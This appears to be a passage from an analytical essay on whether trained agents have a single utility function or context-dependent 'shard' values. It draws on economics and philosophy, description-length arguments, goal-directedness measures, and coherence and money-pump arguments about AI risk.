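Programs A and B fall under the first half of the dilemma, because they choose differently after an edit, a complaint or a correction. Someone could therefore accept Gul and Pesendorfer's standard and still tell the programs apart, as long as choices made after an intervention count as evidence. The standard excludes reading the code. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* objects that Gul and Pesendorfer dismiss some information-processing variables but not others, without a good reason, and that they overlook how researchers test theories in practice. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009)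 argues that even standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List give the most thorough reply in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016). They define behaviorism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing behavior. Mentalism, which they defend, is the view that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. They think behaviorists confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. For example, a paleobiologist's evidence consists of fossils and rocks, but the theories are about how life evolved. They also see no reason to fix in advance what may count as evidence, since microscopes and particle colliders have repeatedly let scientists observe what earlier ones could only postulate.

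Dietrich and List argue that we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories are committed to. Physicists accepted quarks on this basis, and the best theories of choice include preferences and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes decision theory as being as much about beliefs and desires as about choice. However, this argument doesn't favor shards over utility functions. If expected utility theory were the best theory of how people choose, we should accept that people have utility functions. Dietrich and List leave open whether it is. They reject Gul and Pesendorfer's demand that a theory should describe people as maximizing something, and they treat rules of thumb and a more complex system of constraints as legitimate alternatives. If they are right, whether an agent has one utility function or many context-dependent values is a factual question that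 neither side can settle by definition.

Dietrich and List apply this to Sen's polite dinner guest, whose choices fit at least two explanations. She may have complicated preferences over pairs of fruits and contexts, or she may have a simple preference for large apples and follow a norm of politeness. The explanations differ in the process behind her choices, and might lead us to expect different answers if we asked for her reasons. They may also differ in how well they fit what we know about her in other situations. Dietrich and List use terms from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who calls a model paramorphic if it gets only the choices right and homeomorphic if it also gets the process right. Read as u(drink, place), program B's nine numbers would be a paramorphic model of program A in training, because they give the right drinks but wrongly imply that A stores a separate value for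 each place.

Philosophers have also warned against reading too much into the theorems that connect preferences to utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. Likewise, the fact that we can represent someone's preferences as if they maximized utility gives us no reason to think the representation describes their state of mind.

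In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which Meacham and Weisberg understand as dispositions to act, stay the same. He now attaches a high utility to putting Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, because it depends only on his preferences.

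One could object that a utility with no influence on what Holmes does isn't really a utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an additional assumption about how minds work, one that doesn't follow from the theorem. Either way, the example shows why the position needs both representation and causation. A network might contain a signal that tracks the value of juice perfectly but has no effect on what the network does. Reading that signal would show that the network represents the value, but we would have to change the signal to find out whether the value drives the network's choices.

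*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* raises a different objection to Dietrich and List. Functionalism holds that a state is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays. The paper argues that functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, so there is no sharp line between mentalism and behaviorism. Applied to programs A and B, this would mean that "A has one value for juice" only summarizes how A responds to complaints and corrections. A shard theorist can accept that, because the summary is still true of A and false of B, and a record of their choices in training doesn't reveal this difference. The objection is more serious for anyone who thinks two agents can differ in their values even if they would respond alike to everything that could happen to them.

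### Copies and mixtures

The phrase "inside the agent" is also ambiguous, because one computation can be described at several levels. Suppose an engineer speeds up program A by storing a copy of its table in each place and adding a routine that passes every learned change to all the copies. As in the original A, a complaint at home still affects what the program does at school, and so does retraining. But if someone edits the home copy by hand, bypassing the routine, only the choice at home changes, as in B.

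Both results are correct, since editing reveals how the program stores its values and retraining reveals how it revises them. How an agent revises its values matters more for predicting what further experience will do to it, but anyone who plans to intervene directly on a network's internals also needs to know how the network stores them.

Dietrich and List think it is an empirical question which level of description reveals the most tractable regularities in a system. If a cat's owner is preparing food, we can predict that the cat will come to the kitchen because it wants to eat and believes there is food there. If it then smells food in the living room, we can easily revise the prediction. Revising a prediction based on the cat's individual neurons would be hopeless. Similarly, "it has one value for juice" could be the best description of a network in which no single number stands for juice.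 So a value for juice that is spread over thousands of weights is no evidence that the network has thousands of values.

The two programs also become harder to distinguish if a shared table includes place as an input. If the table has a separate entry for every drink in every place, it is program B with its three tables combined into one, and the choice between "one utility function" and "three context-dependent values" is a matter of notation. A and B differ in whether the numbers for each place can vary independently, not in how many tables they use.

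In many agents, they may be partly independent. Consider a third program that calculates the value of a drink in a place as

v(drink, place) = b(drink) + a(drink, place)

where b is a general value for the drink and a is an adjustment for the place. If every a is zero, this is program A, and if every b is zero, it is program B. Suppose the child complains about juice at home, and training lowers its value there by 1. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, would adjust both terms equally, because they contribute equally to the result. So b falls by 0.5, a falls by 0.5, and the value of juice at school falls by 0.5 as well. Half of the change has spilled over to school, compared with all of it in program A and none in program B.

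For agents like this, we can put a number on how far values are shared, and that number could differ between juice and milk. Shard theorists don't expect complete separation either. They expect shards to share one model of the world, for example, and don't think of each shard as a small person with its own beliefs. Some spillover therefore wouldn't refute shard theory, and a small adjustment for context would hardly refute the view that the agent has a single utility function. Shard theory doesn't currently specify how much spillover to expect, so it is hard to say what result would count against it.

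### What kind of thing a shard is

Part of the difficulty is that shard theorists have had no formal definition to offer in answer to Krakovna's question about what kind of object a shard is. She also complained that Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them, which left it unclear whether his claims conflicted with anyone else's. She thought it was a bad sign that someone outside his team had written the clearest summary of the theory.

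Turner conceded in 2023 that shard theory needed more precision. He argued that others could still check the informal theory's predictions, such as his own about where a maze-solving network would go. He added that studying the network had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of a "shard-based agent". It is fair to judge a forecast by whether it comes true, but other people may be unable to derive the same forecast from an informal theory, and a success might then owe more to the forecaster's intuition than to the theory. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* similarly called shard theory a theory of human values that might become one about trained agents once it made enough concrete and formalized predictions.

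In November 2023, LessWrong still defined shards informally, as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks", whether biological or artificial. Defining a shard as a computation partly answers Krakovna, but the definition doesn't specify where one computation ends and the next begins. Program B could therefore contain three shards, one for each place, or nine, one for each number.

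Economics has a more exact definition of something similar, and it predates shard theory. Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016) models an agent who sees each option as a bundle of properties. A function M specifies which properties matter to the agent in each context K, and a preference relation ranks bundles of properties. The agent reduces each option to its properties in M(K) and picks the option whose remaining bundle ranks highest.

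In the model, context can matter in two ways. An agent's motivation is context-variant if M(K) changes, so that the agent cares about different things in different contexts. In one example, a man called Coco is indifferent between fruits until the smell of chocolate makes him hungry, and then he takes the largest. Motivation is context-related if the properties that matter to the agent include facts about the context, or about how an option relates to it. In another example, Pauline thinks it impolite to take the last fruit of its kind, and does so only if every fruit on offer is the last of its kind.

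Anna and Ben differ in this way. For Ben, M contains only "is coffee" when he can smell coffee and only "is tea" when he can't. He prefers a drink with a property in M to one without, so he drinks coffee at work and tea at home. For Anna, M is the same everywhere and contains the property "belongs here", which coffee has among her colleagues and tea has in her kitchen. If their kitchens smelled like the corridor, M would change for Ben but not for Anna, so only he would switch to coffee.

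This is a good formal model of a value that is active in some situations and absent in others. It also avoids a problem with the translation into utilities, which required ranking tea at home against coffee at work. Ben's preference relation need not rank "is tea" against "is coffee", because the two properties never matter to him at the same time. The model's flexibility is also limited. Two contexts with the same relevant properties must have the same M, so a theorist who says that Ben cares about different things on two occasions has to identify some difference between them. Dietrich and List also reject allowing every logically possible property, which would let the theorist explain anything.

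They note, however, that the same model can be read in two ways. Either Ben has fixed preferences over drinks as he perceives them, and his perception varies with the context, or he has varying preferences over drinks as an outsider would describe them, and the drinks stay the same. The first reading sounds like a utility function and the second like context-dependent values, although the mechanism is identical. The contrast between Ben and Anna holds on both readings because it depends on whether M changes.

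The model would need additions before it could serve as a definition of a shard. A property either matters in a context or doesn't, so the model can't represent a weakly active juice-shard, or two shards pulling in opposite directions with different strengths. It also leaves out reinforcement, which is supposed to explain why these influences exist and which of them belong to the same shard. A researcher with a trained network would still need a method for finding M in its weights.

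## The argument that the better description is the one that predicts

Some people who have to predict agents without being able to look inside them take a middle position in the dispute. They accept that both descriptions are always available, and prefer whichever is shorter and better at predicting new cases. On this view, an agent has a utility function to the extent that assuming one helps us predict what it will do.

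The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In what he called the physical stance, we predict a system from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the intentional stance, we treat it "as if it were a rational agent" and expect it to do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. The first is a falling stone. Newtonian physics predicts that it follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is colder than the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a Go program. The network's weights look like a huge list of arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go"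 is short and predicts its moves well, even when it only reacts to the board and doesn't search ahead. So a system can have a goal in Dennett's sense without planning.

Taking the intentional stance is optional, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are usually many ways to interpret one system as an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) suggests turning Dennett's view into a rule for choosing among these interpretations by how well they predict or explain the system's behavior.

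In an early exchange on LessWrong, two commenters argued about whether utility functions meet this standard for people. One called them "a universal modelling tool" that can model any computable agent, and thought it no more important that people work differently inside than that a computer model of a bridge contains no atoms. The other replied that this universality makes utility functions a poor model of people. Enough crystal spheres can also fit the motions of the planets, but Newton's theory does it in fewer bits. Similarly, the commenter claimed, describing a person's "interests and tolerances" takes fewer bits than a utility function that predicts the same behavior. A model that could fit anything has to spread its probability over every possible behavior, which leaves little for the behavior that occurs.

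The second commenter was right that it is a weakness for a description to fit any behavior. But descriptions in terms of interests and tolerances can be just as flexible, and neither commenter measured how many bits each description needs.

### Counting the bits

Suppose we want to record which drink the commuter would pick from each possible pair among ten drinks. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so listing her choices takes 45 bits. If her choices follow a ranking, we only need to specify which of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings is hers, which takes log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. Now suppose she makes these choices both at home and at work, for a total of 90 choices.

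| Hypothesis | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern, every choice listed | 2 × 45 | 90 |
| Two unrelated rankings | 2 × 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Two rankings that differ by moving one drink | 21.8 + log₂(10 × 9) | 28.3 |
| One ranking for both places | 21.8 | 21.8 |

For the third hypothesis, we give the ranking at home and then name the drink that moves (ten possibilities) and its new position (nine), which takes another 6.5 bits.

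The shorter hypotheses also predict more. Her choices at home determine all 45 choices at work if she has one ranking, and none if her rankings at home and at work are unrelated.

The best hypothesis depends on what she chooses. Suppose coffee is last in her ranking at home and first at work, while the other drinks keep their order. Nine of her 45 choices at work then go against the ranking from home. We could keep a single ranking and list the nine exceptions. There are about 886 million ways to pick nine choices out of 45, so the list takes 29.7 bits, and the total with the ranking is 51.5 bits. If we instead say that coffee moves, the total is only 28.3 bits.

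If one choice at work departs from the ranking, identifying it takes log₂(45), or 5.5 bits. The total is then 27.3 bits, and the shortest description is that she has one ranking and slipped once. But if she goes through all 45 pairs at work three times and makes the same exception each time, listing three exceptions among 135 choices takes 18.6 bits. That brings the total to 40.4 bits, and the context-dependent description is again the shorter one, by 12 bits.

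None of this favors shards over utility functions. Leaving ties aside, one function u(drink, place) allows the same 10! × 10! patterns of choice as two rankings, so specifying a pattern takes 43.6 bits with either description. If only coffee's rank changes between places, it takes 28.3 bits with either.

One could also put all twenty combinations of drink and place in a single ranking, which takes log₂(20!), or 61.1 bits. The extra 17.5 bits record comparisons between combinations in different places, and none of the 90 choices involves such a comparison. If she acts on these comparisons elsewhere, a shard theorist's description needs the 17.5 bits too.

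Length therefore separates simple hypotheses from complex ones, but not the utility-function notation from the context-dependent one. A utility function constructed from a policy, as Shah's is, takes about as many bits to write down as the policy, and so does a list with a separate value for every history.

### The shortest program

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's point that everything maximizes some utility function, but proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximizer of expected utility. A robot that just twitches fails this test, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it perfectly. A program that models the whole world and works out that twitching has the best consequences according to some peculiar utility function would be longer and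 no more accurate.

Many context-dependent agents also fail the test. "Tea at home, coffee at work" is a short program with no model of the world. But if the commuter crosses the street for coffee when the office machine breaks, and borrows a kettle when her kettle at home breaks, a program that gives her one goal for each place may become shorter than a list of all her reactions. Her values would still depend on context, but she would be goal-directed within each context.

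Fernandez also offered a version that depends on the observer, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you can predict it best by treating it as a maximizer. Shah replied that this proves too much if it is meant to support an argument about AI risk, because many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not worry that it will take over the world. His example is a good objection to the observer's version but a weaker one to the shortest-program version, which doesn't depend on what a laptop's owner knows. Another commenter pointed out a practical problem with both versions. To find out whether a maximizer is the best model of an AI system, one has to work out how the system would behave in many situations, and by then one could check directly whether it would deceive anyone.

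### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into competing hypotheses. A device is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each history. An agent has a utility function u, and its policy π_u picks one of the best actions for u most of the time and makes a mistake with some probability ε. Each hypothesis is a weighted average over many possible devices or agents:

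M_device = Σ w_d · d(actions | observations)

M_agent = Σ w_u · π_u(actions | observations)

The weights w are prior probabilities, and the most general version gives a device whose description is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle reacted only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, while under each agent hypothesis it wanted to reach one of the balloons. The score for a hypothesis is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the triangle's path, so lower is better. When the triangle ran in circles, the device hypotheses scored 18.0 and the agent hypotheses 37.5. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the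 device hypotheses scored 18.2 and the agent hypotheses 11.3.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The devices scored 64.5 and the agents with a single goal scored 92.1, so the triangle looked like a device. But agents that could switch goals had the lowest score, 30.3, so including them made the triangle look like an agent. An agent with context-dependent values could likewise look like either a device or an agent, depending on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

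Switching goals differs from having context-dependent values. In this model a switch can happen at any step t with probability 1/(t + 1), whatever the surroundings, and each switch adds a penalty of about ln(t + 1) + ln(4) to the score, which is 5.5 at step 60. If the triangle always chased the blue balloon in one room and the green balloon in another, the model would add such a penalty every time the triangle changed rooms. A model that assigns a goal to each room would add a penalty of ln(4 × 4), or 2.8, only once. Shard theorists expect to find this kind of link between goals and context, and adding agents with room-specific goals to the comparison would be a fair test of whether they are right about a given system.

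The comparison is less informative when the devices include every computable rule. Some of those rules compute what a maximizer would do and output that action, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed amount of code more than describing it as a maximizer. Orseau and colleagues suggest that a prior that also penalizes computation time would greatly weaken this effect.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

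MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance a utility function predicts an agent's choices. For a single decision, they assume that an agent with utility function U takes action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s])

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β expresses how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best. They use this formula because, of all the policies that reach a given expected utility, it is the most random and so assumes the least. With n available actions, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

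MEG = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two actions.

The MEG of an agent with context-dependent values depends on which variables U can depend on. Suppose the commuter always chooses tea at home and coffee at work, and spends 80 percent of her mornings at home. If U can depend only on the drink, the best prediction is an 80 percent chance of tea everywhere, and her MEG is 0.19. If she then starts spending half her mornings at work, her MEG drops to 0, although she still chooses the same drink in each place. If U can depend on both the drink and the place,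 her MEG is 0.69 in both cases.

MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully visible only if U can depend on the instruction. They also note that if U can depend on the agent's own actions and is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. So someone has to decide how finely to describe outcomes before using their measure, or else add a penalty for complex utility functions, which they mention as an alternative. The penalty for the commuter would be small. Ranking two drinks takes one bit and ranking them separately in two places takes two, and when she divides her mornings equally between the two places, the second bit saves one bit every morning in describing her choice.

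The utility function with the highest MEG need not be the one that produced the behavior. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had agents move optimally toward a goal region next to a cliff. As the region grew, the agents' MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well on it. But their MEG stayed high when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the region. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest squares predicted the agents' behavior better than the reward they were maximizing.

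*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that such scores cannot be objective, because they show only how well a formal model fits a system. Their example is a mouse whose path through a maze may not reveal whether it wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Dennett's followers can accept most of this, but it means that whether an agent has context-dependent values can be answered only relative to a set of variables and a range of situations.

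A newer measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), separates goals from ability by comparing an agent's performance with the best it could achieve given its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. An agent with strongly context-dependent values could score near 1 on one task and near 0 on another, despite being equally capable at both. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that language models' scores generalize across tasks, which is some evidence that their goal-directedness does not vary this sharply.

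An experiment by Arghal and colleagues gives some evidence for context-dependence. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids toward a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. A utility function that values only the goal square doesn't predict this. An attraction to keys that becomes active in grid puzzles would predict it, but so would a utility function with a small constant bonus for keys. To choose between these two explanations, the experiment would have to vary the context, for example by describing the same key as an ornament.

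It is also hard to say in advance which description will predict new cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, and constructs two models of the world that agree on everything the AI has observed. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment now succeeds 20 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. In the other, the first succeeds 80 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. An AI that wants to cure patients would choose differently depending on which model it had learned, and its earlier behavior would not reveal which one that was. A prediction about a new situation may therefore be wrong because it mistakes the agent's beliefs, even if the account of its values is correct.

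### The man in the lab coat

One proponent of shard theory, replying to Udell's summary of it, argued that the theory does limit what we should expect. People obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, as in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, but not because a small dog or a bright blue painting is in the room. Shard theorists would say that obedience to people like doctors has been reinforced in the past, so similar situations now activate the same influences. They would not expect the dog or the painting to make normal people especially deferential.

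This is a real restriction, but it comes from the learning history. Context-dependence alone allows deference to depend on anything, even the presence of a chihuahua. Specifying the right trigger out of a thousand possible ones takes about 10 bits, and a theory saves those bits only if it can derive the trigger from the person's past. For example, shard theorists should expect someone who grew up with a strict teacher who always carried a chihuahua to be more deferential around chihuahuas.

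Someone who prefers utility functions can appeal to the same history. Experience could have taught people that obeying doctors usually turns out well, so that their utility function is constant and only their beliefs depend on who is giving the orders. Or experience could have shaped a utility function u(action, who is present). Either way, the dog has no effect. So the example supports the claim that values come from reinforcement, but not the claim that they are context-dependent.

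A better test would change people's beliefs and leave the trigger in place. Suppose the participants are sincerely convinced that the man is an actor who knows nothing about the experiment. If they obeyed only because they trusted his expertise, they should stop. If the coat itself activates a habit of deference, some of them should still find it hard to refuse. For the test to be fair, shard theorists have to specify the relevant history before they see the result, because a history inferred from the behavior it is meant to explain can't rule out any result.

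### Telling values from errors

Even complete and accurate predictions of a person's behavior may not determine what that person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because the planner could ignore rewards and always produce π.

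One might hope that the simplest pair is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann list three absurd pairs that are all nearly as short as a description of the policy itself:

- The person values nothing, and the planner simply produces π.
- The person values each action that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person disvalues each action that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

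The reasonable pair of goals and planning always has a reversed counterpart of almost the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite but plans so badly that they always achieve the original goals. MEG has the same problem, since a mouse that always runs away from cheese gets the full 0.69 for a utility function that rewards getting the cheese.

Some readers objected that similar reasoning would undermine physics. One can always combine an empty initial state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, yet physicists still expect simplicity to lead them to the real laws. If someone's actual values and way of planning are together the simplest source of their behavior, then the three absurd pairs take slightly longer to describe, so simplicity rules them out. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, so the objection has some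 force, though it doesn't rule out the reversed pair.

All these pairs predict the same behavior, but a friend who wants to bring the commuter a drink at the office needs to know which one is right. The 6.5 bits that move coffee to the top of her ranking at work could describe her values, in which case she wants coffee there. They could equally describe her planner, if she wants tea everywhere and the smell of the corridor makes her choose wrongly. Or she might want tea but wrongly believe that the office tea is stale. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

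McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, avoid separating beliefs from desires by attributing to a system states that combine features of both. That may be enough for prediction, but the friend still has to decide between tea and coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann think people make such judgments by relying on shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They think no amount of observed behavior can supply these assumptions.

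## What coherence arguments do and do not constrain

Some writers on AI risk think we can know something about how a very capable agent chooses before we observe any of its choices. They rely on coherence arguments, according to which an agent that does not maximize expected utility will lose something it cares about. If competent agents avoid such losses, they must look like utility maximizers. An agent whose values shift with context would then be either incompetent or a utility maximizer after all.

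### The fruit money pump

The best-known defender of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk since the early 2000s. In his Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he argues that AI systems would have reason to follow expected utility because agents who depart from it waste things they want.

The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences. In a version Yudkowsky gave in a comment under Shah's 2018 essay, an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and would pay a penny to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to trade for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, leaving it with the fruit it started with and three cents less.

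| Trade | Agent gives | Agent gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1¢ | Cherry | 1¢ |
| 2 | Cherry and 1¢ | Banana | 2¢ |
| 3 | Banana and 1¢ | Apple | 3¢ |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. Its preferences have not changed, so it will accept the first trade again, and a thousand rounds will cost it $30. No utility function over fruit can represent these cyclic preferences. An agent that ranked the three fruits would reach its favorite after at most two trades and then stop.

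An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody sets out to cheat it. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who made an early version of the argument. Someone who prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis. This person is following a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the person cares about and better in none.

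The money-pump argument doesn't show that real agents are free of such cycles, so Yudkowsky also argues that almost any training that grades an AI system on later results will penalize strategies that run in circles. He thinks evolution does too, and that this is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires.

### Preferences that refer to the path

The agent loses something to the money pump only if all it wants is fruit and money. An agent that enjoyed bargaining, and would gladly pay a penny for each trade, would lose nothing by paying three cents for three trades. Katja Grace's essay on goal-directed behavior for AI Impacts gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could call this a money pump, but she wanted to spend some time in Paris and come back.

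Preferences that refer to the situation can avoid exploitation in the same way. Suppose Anna wants tea at home and coffee at work. She might carry a flask and pay a cent to swap the drink in it when she gets to work, and again when she gets home. Every evening she has the same drink in the flask as the evening before and is two cents poorer, but she has had the drink she wanted in each place, which is what she paid for.

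Turner thinks utility theory often misleads people here. He wrote that coherence theorems require consistent preferences over lotteries of outcomes, but "they don't prescribe what outcomes are". If outcomes are whole histories, an agent that ends up with the same apple and less money is not necessarily worse off, since it may have wanted exactly that history.

Shah's conclusion that an intelligent agent need not pursue goals therefore holds even if nobody can exploit the agent. His examples include a robot that twitches at random and an agent that always takes the option labeled "A". Neither has anything it wants that a trader could take. Such an agent could even have an excellent model of the world, as long as the model didn't affect its actions.

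He also proposed testing the intuition that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows AI to be dangerous by considering a world without chance, which an AI system can predict perfectly. Such a world has no lotteries, so the theorem requires little more than that the system's preferences be transitive. Someone who thinks advanced AI would be dangerous in our world would presumably think so in that one too. But it is hard to see how transitivity alone could make a system dangerous, so the danger must come from some other assumption about the system's preferences.

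Shah still thinks people are likely to build AI systems that have goals. He would also expect an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple, which rules out a long list of arbitrary actions. One reviewer of his essay thought he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer read coherence arguments as showing only that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah can accept that conditional claim, and so can a shard theorist who doubts that trained agents pursue goals in the required sense.

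### Whether training makes outcomes matter

In his comment, posted years after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky objected that Shah had lost track of the original argument. An agent that trades in circles can always be described as having an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades. But reinforcement learning, he wrote, "would crush out" such preferences. If an agent's reward depends on how much money it has left, training will weaken whatever makes it trade in circles.

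Another commenter replied that the argument must first establish that the agent cares about outcomes, and then that a highly competent agent of this kind will do the things people worry about, such as acquiring power. According to the commenter, Shah's point was only that the first step can't be skipped.

The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had now given a reason to believe it, which is that developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where an automatic program checks whether the system's result is right. The commenter even expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but stressed that no theorem guarantees this.

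To show how much depends on the premise, the commenter described a class of high school students who trade in a pretend stock market. They want the prices on the ticker to match their favorite funny numbers, and they don't care how much pretend money they end up with. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone objected that these students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders with coherent strategies. Prices probably would become coherent that way, but because the traders had been replaced. The students would have lost nothing they cared about, so none of them would have had a reason to trade differently.

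Yudkowsky's claim about training is plausible for preferences that lower an agent's grade, but many preferences about paths and situations don't. If two corridors are equally short, an agent that always takes the left one gets the same grade as an agent that doesn't. Training on results can also create context-dependent values when different behavior succeeds in different places. Program B got a perfect record by using a separate table of drinks for each place.

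Some developers also deliberately grade the path an agent takes. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) propose rewarding the outcome and penalizing the path for agents that do things like make phone calls, because such agents have to respect limits that don't affect the outcome, such as how often they can call. An agent trained this way might come to care about how it gets its results. So whether an agent cares only about outcomes depends partly on what its developers choose to grade.

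### The preferences an agent actually has

Grace argues that coherence depends on the beliefs and preferences an agent actually has, so coherence arguments keep some force no matter what utility function an observer can fit to its behavior. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for.

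If the program's actual goals are for its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and it weighs these goals differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards and has a reason to change. It still has that reason even if an observer can explain its behavior by supposing that it values agreeing to things.

Grace makes the same point with two parked cars. The couple in one car are happy to sit and talk. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off. Knowing what is going on inside the cars therefore helps us predict what each couple will do.

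She also points out that coherence arguments can be informative without ruling anything out, as long as they make some behavior less likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accordingly concludes that advanced systems need not be coherent, but will face some pressure to become more coherent. The pressure could come from the agent itself, its makers or competition.

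This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Shah's construction makes every agent safe from criticism, but it requires facts about an agent's preferences that go beyond its behavior, and Ngo was right that Grace had not defined them. In a program like the gym assistant, though, researchers could look for these facts with the kinds of edits and retraining that distinguish program A from program B.

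On Grace's account, some context-dependent values are coherent. She describes an agent that values a red ball as much as fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days, and she sees no internal pressure on it to change. Its makers might still object. If they would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and their AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, they and the AI could have done better together.

Whether the agent can be exploited depends on why it values red balls more on Tuesdays. If it wants one to play with that day, it isn't exploited when it gives up more for one, because a red ball is more useful to it on Tuesday, just as an umbrella is more useful in the rain. But suppose the balls last, and Tuesday only makes the agent want them more. A trader can then buy the agent's red ball for eleven blue balls on Monday and sell it back for fourteen on Tuesday. The agent ends up with the same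 red ball and three fewer blue ones, which is worse by both its Monday and its Tuesday values.

### Agents that cannot compare everything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, raised a different objection to coherence arguments in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that none of the theorems people cite proves that an agent will follow a dominated strategy in some situation if no utility function represents its preferences.

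The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are sure to lose money, but they don't constrain what the person wants. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley thinks the weak point is completeness, the axiom that an agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would be enough to make her prefer it. But she may still prefer neither. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

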